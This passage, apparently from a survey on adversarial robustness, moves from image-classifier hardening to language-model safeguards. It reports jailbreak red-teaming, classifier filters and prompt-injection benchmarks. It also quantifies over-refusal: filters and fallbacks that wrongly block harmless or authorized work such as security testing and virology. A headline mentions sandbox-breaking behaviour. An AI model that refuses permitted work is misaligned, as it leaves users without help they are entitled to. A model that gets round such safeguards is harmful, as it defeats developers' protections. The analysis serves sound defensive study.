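Fog and contrast were also the exceptions in Kireev and colleagues' tests, where every method they tried, including noise training, lowered accuracy on both. This is probably because these two corruptions make real detail faint. If low contrast reduces every difference in brightness to a tenth, an edge of 60 steps on the 0-to-255 scale becomes an edge of 6. A network trained to ignore changes of up to 8 steps has learned to ignore an edge that faint. Noise and blur leave strong edges in place and mostly disturb fine detail, which is closer to what an attacker does.

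Robust accuracy also falls in the same conditions. Li and colleagues found that a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the ordinary test set came with a gain of only about one point on foggy ImageNet pictures.

If the expected change is known, training on that change works better than adversarial training. Gulshad and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on six other alterations: stretching, a large dark spot, noise, wave-like distortion, faded colours and blur. For a fair comparison, they set the strength of each so that it lowered a standard network's accuracy by about 10 points. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of five datasets. Training on stretching, dark spots or wave-like distortion did not lower it on any, and these networks also resisted alterations left out of their training better than the adversarially trained ones did.

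The four datasets where adversarial training did harm had between 50 and 230 categories, many of them similar, such as species of birds or models of cars. The fifth dataset, CIFAR-10, has only ten categories, and they are very different from one another. Telling two similar birds apart can depend on a faint marking, the kind of detail that adversarial training trains a network to ignore.

When nobody can write a formula for a natural change, such as snow or a shift in brightness, a separate network can learn to imitate it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes training classifiers with such a network. On photographs of street signs, these classifiers did better than the alternatives when the weather was more severe than in their training pictures. However, the defender must know which change to expect, and worst-case training was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

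### Backgrounds and other misleading clues

Some changes in the data break a correlation that the network learned to use. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a network can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird and then misclassify a duck in a field. Researchers call the bird a core feature and the water a spurious one.

Moayeri and colleagues found that hardening can strengthen this dependence. Suppose that a model predicts a number from two features that almost always have the same value. The core feature determines the answer, and the spurious one merely goes along with it. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and the predictions will be nearly identical. They differ in how far an attacker can move the prediction:

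| Weights (core, spurious) | Largest shift, ℓ2 budget ε | Largest shift, ℓ∞ budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71ε | 1.00ε |

An ℓ2 attacker has one budget to divide among the features, so spreading the weights weakens the attack by 29%, and adversarial training favors the second model. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so spreading the weights doesn't weaken the attack. Using the spurious feature does weaken it if that feature has a larger scale. If its values are always three times those of the core feature, a model can use it with a third of the weight, which reduces the largest ℓ∞ shift to a third.

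If the spurious feature becomes unrelated to the core one, and both have variance 1, the model with weights of 1 and 0 still predicts correctly, but the other model has an average squared error of 0.5.

The 20 ResNets behaved much as this predicts. Ten had been hardened against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, and each set covered five budgets at two network sizes. On ObjectNet, where the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints are unusual, hardened networks lost more accuracy than their lower clean accuracy could explain. Moayeri and colleagues then used pictures of objects cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. The ResNet-50 hardened with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks were more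 sensitive to the swap than the standard ones.

More recent theory suggests that ℓ∞ hardening can sometimes help. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied two Gaussian features, one core and one spurious. They trained a linear classifier, altered the training data to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. The effect on error depended on which feature separated the classes more easily.

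A simplified version shows why. Suppose the class centres are at ±2 for the core feature and ±1 for the spurious one, with equal noise. A classifier that weights each feature in proportion to its centres' distance from zero gives the core feature twice the weight of the spurious one. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves the centres to ±1.5 and ±0.5, so a classifier trained on the attacked data gives the core feature three times the weight. If the spurious feature's centres are the ones farther apart, the same attack makes the classifier depend on that feature more.

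Wang and colleagues also found that when the spurious feature matches the label only moderately often, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced the model's dependence on it over a broad range of settings. Standard adversarial training gave similar results. But all their data were artificial, and a defender rarely knows which features in real photographs are easy for a network to learn.

Hardening could do real harm in medical imaging. Moayeri and colleagues cite studies of networks that detected pneumonia or COVID-19 in X-rays partly from marks specific to each hospital, and that did badly at new hospitals. Their own experiments didn't include medical images, so it is unknown whether hardening makes such networks worse. The ℓ2 results are a good reason to test a hardened X-ray classifier on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

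### When training examples are few or unlike the real inputs

Hardening can improve accuracy on ordinary inputs when training data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and hardened networks on subsets of different sizes. With few examples, the hardened networks had higher clean accuracy, by a larger margin on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The advantage disappeared as the training sets grew, and with all the data the hardened networks were less accurate than the standard ones.

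Tsipras and colleagues explain this by comparing adversarial training with data augmentation, which adds cropped or mirrored copies of training pictures. Training on the altered copies teaches the network which differences to ignore. This helps when there are too few original pictures for the network to learn that from them alone, provided the differences are irrelevant to the task.

The shrinking of weights in robust linear regression shows the same effect in numbers. Suppose that the true weight is 1, and that a learner estimates it from *n* examples with an error of variance 1/*n*. Hardening then halves the estimate:

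| Examples | Average squared error, ordinary estimate | Average squared error, halved estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Halving the estimate lowers error when there is only one example, because the ordinary estimate is so noisy, but raises error when there are 100, because the ordinary estimate is already nearly right. Large image datasets are like the 100-example case, which is one reason hardening did not lower error in most of the tests in this section.

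A large dataset can help little, however, if it differs from the inputs the model receives in use. The strongest recent evidence for hardening comes from such a case. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify birds from recordings. The training recordings usually featured one bird at close range, while the test recordings came from fixed microphones in the field, with wind, background noise and several species calling at once.

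In a test of two networks on seven sets of field recordings, adversarial training raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the other. The score measures how well a network ranks the recordings that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species, with 1 being perfect. For the better network, the score rose by 0.04 to 0.07 on five sets and stayed the same on two. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, was on a set with heavy background noise and overlapping calls.

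Gains tended to be larger where the field recordings differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the main method and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal features instead of its answers. With only seven sets, neither figure is strong evidence.

Besides altering the inputs, Heinrich and colleagues altered the network's weights during training, a technique meant to help networks perform well on new data. Their ordinary training altered neither, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the altered inputs. As with PLAT, the method improved results on real data but gave little protection against an attacker. On a scale where 1 means that an attack does no damage, the better of the hardened networks scored 0.15 against attacks a tenth as large as those used in training, and below 0.01 against attacks half as large.

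### Using adversarial pictures without deploying a hardened model

A developer can also train on altered pictures solely to improve accuracy on ordinary ones. AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues, does this by changing how a network uses batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network using averages from the training data. Altered and ordinary pictures produce different averages, and mixed averages suit neither. AdvProp keeps separate normalisation layers for each kind, so the network can learn from altered pictures without distorting how it handles ordinary ones.

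In Taori and colleagues' tests, an AdvProp network reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest of any network trained without extra data, and its effective robustness there was 7.5 points. AdvProp's separate layers may not be essential, though, because Kireev and colleagues reached similar accuracy on corrupted pictures with plain adversarial training and a well-chosen perturbation budget.

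Hardened networks can also be a better starting point for new tasks. Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and retrain it, or just its last layer, on a smaller dataset of their own. Salman and colleagues, as cited by Moayeri and colleagues, found that hardened networks were more accurate than standard ones on the new tasks, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, connect such uses to evidence that hardened networks represent pictures in a way closer to human intuition, but they treat this as a hypothesis that still needs confirming.

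A hardened network can have better average accuracy on a new task and still lose more accuracy when the background is misleading. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layer of their 20 hardened ResNets to tell waterbirds from land birds, using pictures in which 95% of the birds appeared on the expected background. In the test set, half the pictures had the wrong background. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy on those pictures than the standard network of the same design. A developer who starts from a hardened network should therefore check its accuracy separately on the unusual cases.

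## Language models: the cost of hardening counted in refusals

Hardening a language model mostly makes it refuse more ordinary requests, whereas hardening an image classifier makes it mislabel more ordinary pictures. Developers want their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a chemical weapon, and some users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an answer anyway. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. It is much more dangerous than a narrow one because anyone following a long technical process needs many answers.

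A jailbreak can be any text, so the attacker isn't limited to a small perturbation budget. A defender can search the region within 8/255 of a picture, or certify part of it, because nearly everything in it shows the same object. Sentences have no comparable region, because the number of words changed doesn't determine how much the meaning changes. Developers instead measure the share of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts that succeed, or how long paid testers take to find a new one. Like robust accuracy under AutoAttack, these figures can make a defence look stronger than it is.

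The expected-loss formula still applies if *a* is the share of harmless requests that get a proper answer and *r* is the share of harmful ones the system stops. Besides causing refusals, safeguards can make answers weaker or slower, and they use computation on every request.

### Training a model to refuse

The most direct defence is to train the model itself to turn down harmful requests, however users phrase them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much this achieved for a 2024 model from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They took a random tenth of the prompts that paid testers had tried and ran them against four versions of the system:

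| System | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a filter on requests | 2% |
| Safety training and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers, probably because testers had often changed what the question asked to get past the filters. A separate automated test used only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training, and the safety-trained model still answered 86% of them. In both tests, safety training stopped only about one in every seven or eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

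Newer models show the trade-off between the two kinds of error, though less cleanly. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Each model differs from its predecessors in much more than its safety training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of hardening.

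### Filters around the model

Sharma and colleagues put most of the protection in separate language models that check the traffic. They built these classifiers as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content.
2. Have a model without safety training write example requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Translate and paraphrase the examples, add known kinds of jailbreak, and have a model invent new ones.
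4. Train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second scores an answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut it off partway and users needn't wait for a check at the end.
5. Choose the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks while keeping added refusals under preset limits.

Step 3 is a loose form of adversarial training. The classifiers learn from attacked examples, but the attacks are not computed against the current classifier, as they are in PGD. Step 5 fixes the acceptable number of wrongful refusals in advance, whereas a break-even calculation would weigh each one against the harm it prevents.

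An early prototype was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

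An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74% and let through fewer of the testers' recorded attempts. This suggests most of the prototype's wrongful refusals added no protection, although the testers had targeted the prototype and might have done better against the improved version had they targeted it.

A narrower filter, covering only chemical weapons, cut the attack success rate in the automated test from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (0.38 percentage points), an increase that Anthropic reported was not statistically significant. The filter added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

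### Cheaper filters in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight weapons questions, and the table shows how many attacks worked on more than five of them.

| Design | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer (2025) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
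| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

These designs use less computation because most traffic gets only a light check. In the third design, a filter about a third the size of the larger one reads everything and passes on about 10%. If running the larger filter on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The last design replaces the small filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to values the language model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, an eighth as much. Because the first stage refuses nothing, it can be very sensitive without annoying users. Anthropic puts the extra computation at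 about 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured when they ran a version of the 2025 design. Their contrast with the 0.38% reported in 2025 makes the drop look larger. Two of the other designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The robustness ranking is also uncertain. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the drop in computation is much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically develop new ways around defences that used to work.

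### Passing requests to a weaker model

Since June 2026, Anthropic has replaced many refusals with answers from a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. In Fable, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects, and a less capable model answers the ones they flag. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved this fallback and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.8 was at first the only fallback model, but by August Claude Opus 5 was answering the flagged biology requests.

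Many of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company believes are probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic also blocks work that is legitimate when authorized, such as trying to break into a company's network to test its security, because a classifier can't determine who has permission.

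An average of 5% hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the safeguards blocked nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. A filter that a novelist might never notice could make the model almost unusable for a virologist.

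A developer may tighten a model's filter after a reported weakness even if the weakness gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models for about 19 days. Anthropic found that weaker, widely available models could do the same things. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

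The false alarms have since fallen sharply:

| Update (2026) | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer biology handovers |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The August figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the September one from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the November ones from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Multiplying the changes together leaves about 9% of the original biology interventions and 16% of the cybersecurity ones. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and kinds of request.

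Anthropic says that the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If so, many of the earlier refusals came from imprecise classifiers and were avoidable. Refusals also fell in September because Anthropic began allowing Fable to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. This change would reduce refusals even if the classifier were no more accurate.

These interventions can also hurt the developer. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

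### What safeguards cost an agent

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 allow an unusually direct comparison, because Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks in many steps. Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of its tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. Unless chance differences between runs explain part of the gap, the safeguards changed the result on at least 5% of the tasks.

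The right baseline again depends on who is choosing. A vetted security company can get Mythos, so using Fable instead would lower its score by 5.1 points because of the safeguards. A member of the public can't get Mythos, and Fable's 55.8% is still better than the 52.3% of Claude Opus 5, the next model down.

Long tasks give filters more chances to wrongly flag something. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges at random, a task with 200 exchanges has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The filters also check what the model reads, so a file or search result can set one off, as Anthropic warns users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In some tests, a single intervention makes the model fail the task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

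Agents also face attackers who aren't their users. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark of such attacks, run by the security company Gray Swan. But an agent that stopped work whenever it read anything suspicious would also resist every injection, and it would finish few tasks. A defender therefore also needs to know how many tasks the agent completes with and without planted instructions. The Terminal-Bench comparison covers only tasks without them.

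### Harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped

A refusal rate of 0.38% sounds small, but harmful requests may be much rarer than that. Let ρ be the share of requests that are harmful, *f* the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly stops, and *s* the share of harmful ones that it stops and the model alone would have answered. Then

$$\frac{\text{harmless requests stopped}}{\text{harmful requests stopped}}=\frac{(1-\rho)\,f}{\rho\,s}.$$

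The filter lowers expected loss if the average harm from answering a harmful request is greater than this ratio times the loss from one wrongful refusal.

For the 2025 chemical weapons filter, *s* is 86% − 4.4%, or 81.6%. Cunningham and colleagues give no equivalent figure for their 2026 system, so the table uses the same value. For the prototype and for Fable 5 at launch, the table treats the filter as stopping every harmful request, which favours them.

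| Filter | Harmless requests stopped | Ratio if 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful | Ratio if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 440 | 44,000 |
| 2025 chemical weapons filter | 0.38% | 4.7 | 466 |
| 2026 probe and filter | 0.05% | 0.6 | 61 |
| Fable 5 at launch (sessions handed over) | up to 5% | up to 50 | up to 5,000 |

These ratios are somewhat too high because they count every refusal as wrongful, although some of the refused requests were surely harmful. The 2026 system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so if it catches 82% of harmful requests, at most about 1 in 1,600 requests is harmful. For weapons questions on Claude, the true rate may be closer to 1 in 100,000 than to 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000, more than 99% of the requests that the 2025 filter refused would have been harmless.

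Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a user one dollar's worth of time. If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, the 2025 filter is worthwhile when the harmful requests it stops would have done more than $466 of harm on average. Most would have done no harm, so the average depends on rare disasters. If one in a million of these requests would have led to an attack, the attack would have to do $466 million of damage to justify the filter. The threshold is $61 million for the 2026 system and $44 billion for the prototype. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, all three thresholds are about a hundred times lower.

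A chemical or biological attack could plausibly do hundreds of millions of dollars of damage, so the 2026 filter is easy to justify and the 2025 one is defensible. Neither ratio would be justified for a filter against crude jokes, where the worst outcome is minor.

Handing requests over to a weaker model lowers the threshold because the user still gets an answer. If 5% of sessions are handed over and each handover costs one dollar, an attack would have to do about $5 billion of damage to reach it. If the weaker model's answer is nearly as good and the user loses only ten cents, the threshold falls to $500 million.

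A filter's benefit is the harm it prevents, which depends on what attackers could do without the model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this. A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects that flaw. By that standard, blocking the technique that Amazon reported does not justify any wrongful refusals, unless the technique also enables something worse.

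Hardening also adds computing costs. If an answer costs one cent to produce, a 23.7% overhead adds $237 per 100,000 requests. If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, that is about $290 for each harmful request stopped, on top of the $466 cost of wrongful refusals. With a 1% overhead, the computing cost is about $12 for each harmful request stopped.

A defense that stops 95% of attempts may stop a smaller share of attackers, because they can try again. Someone with a 4.4% chance of success per attempt has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, unless the developer closes the account first. But building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues' best tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would have a 0.6% chance of getting all ten.

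The calculation also supports giving vetted users looser safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Suppose a filter blocks nearly every request from a group of biologists, each blocked request costs them $10, and one request in a million is harmful. The filter then costs about $10 million for each harmful request it stops. The same filter costs far less for the general public, who rarely ask about virology, because it blocks few of their harmless requests.
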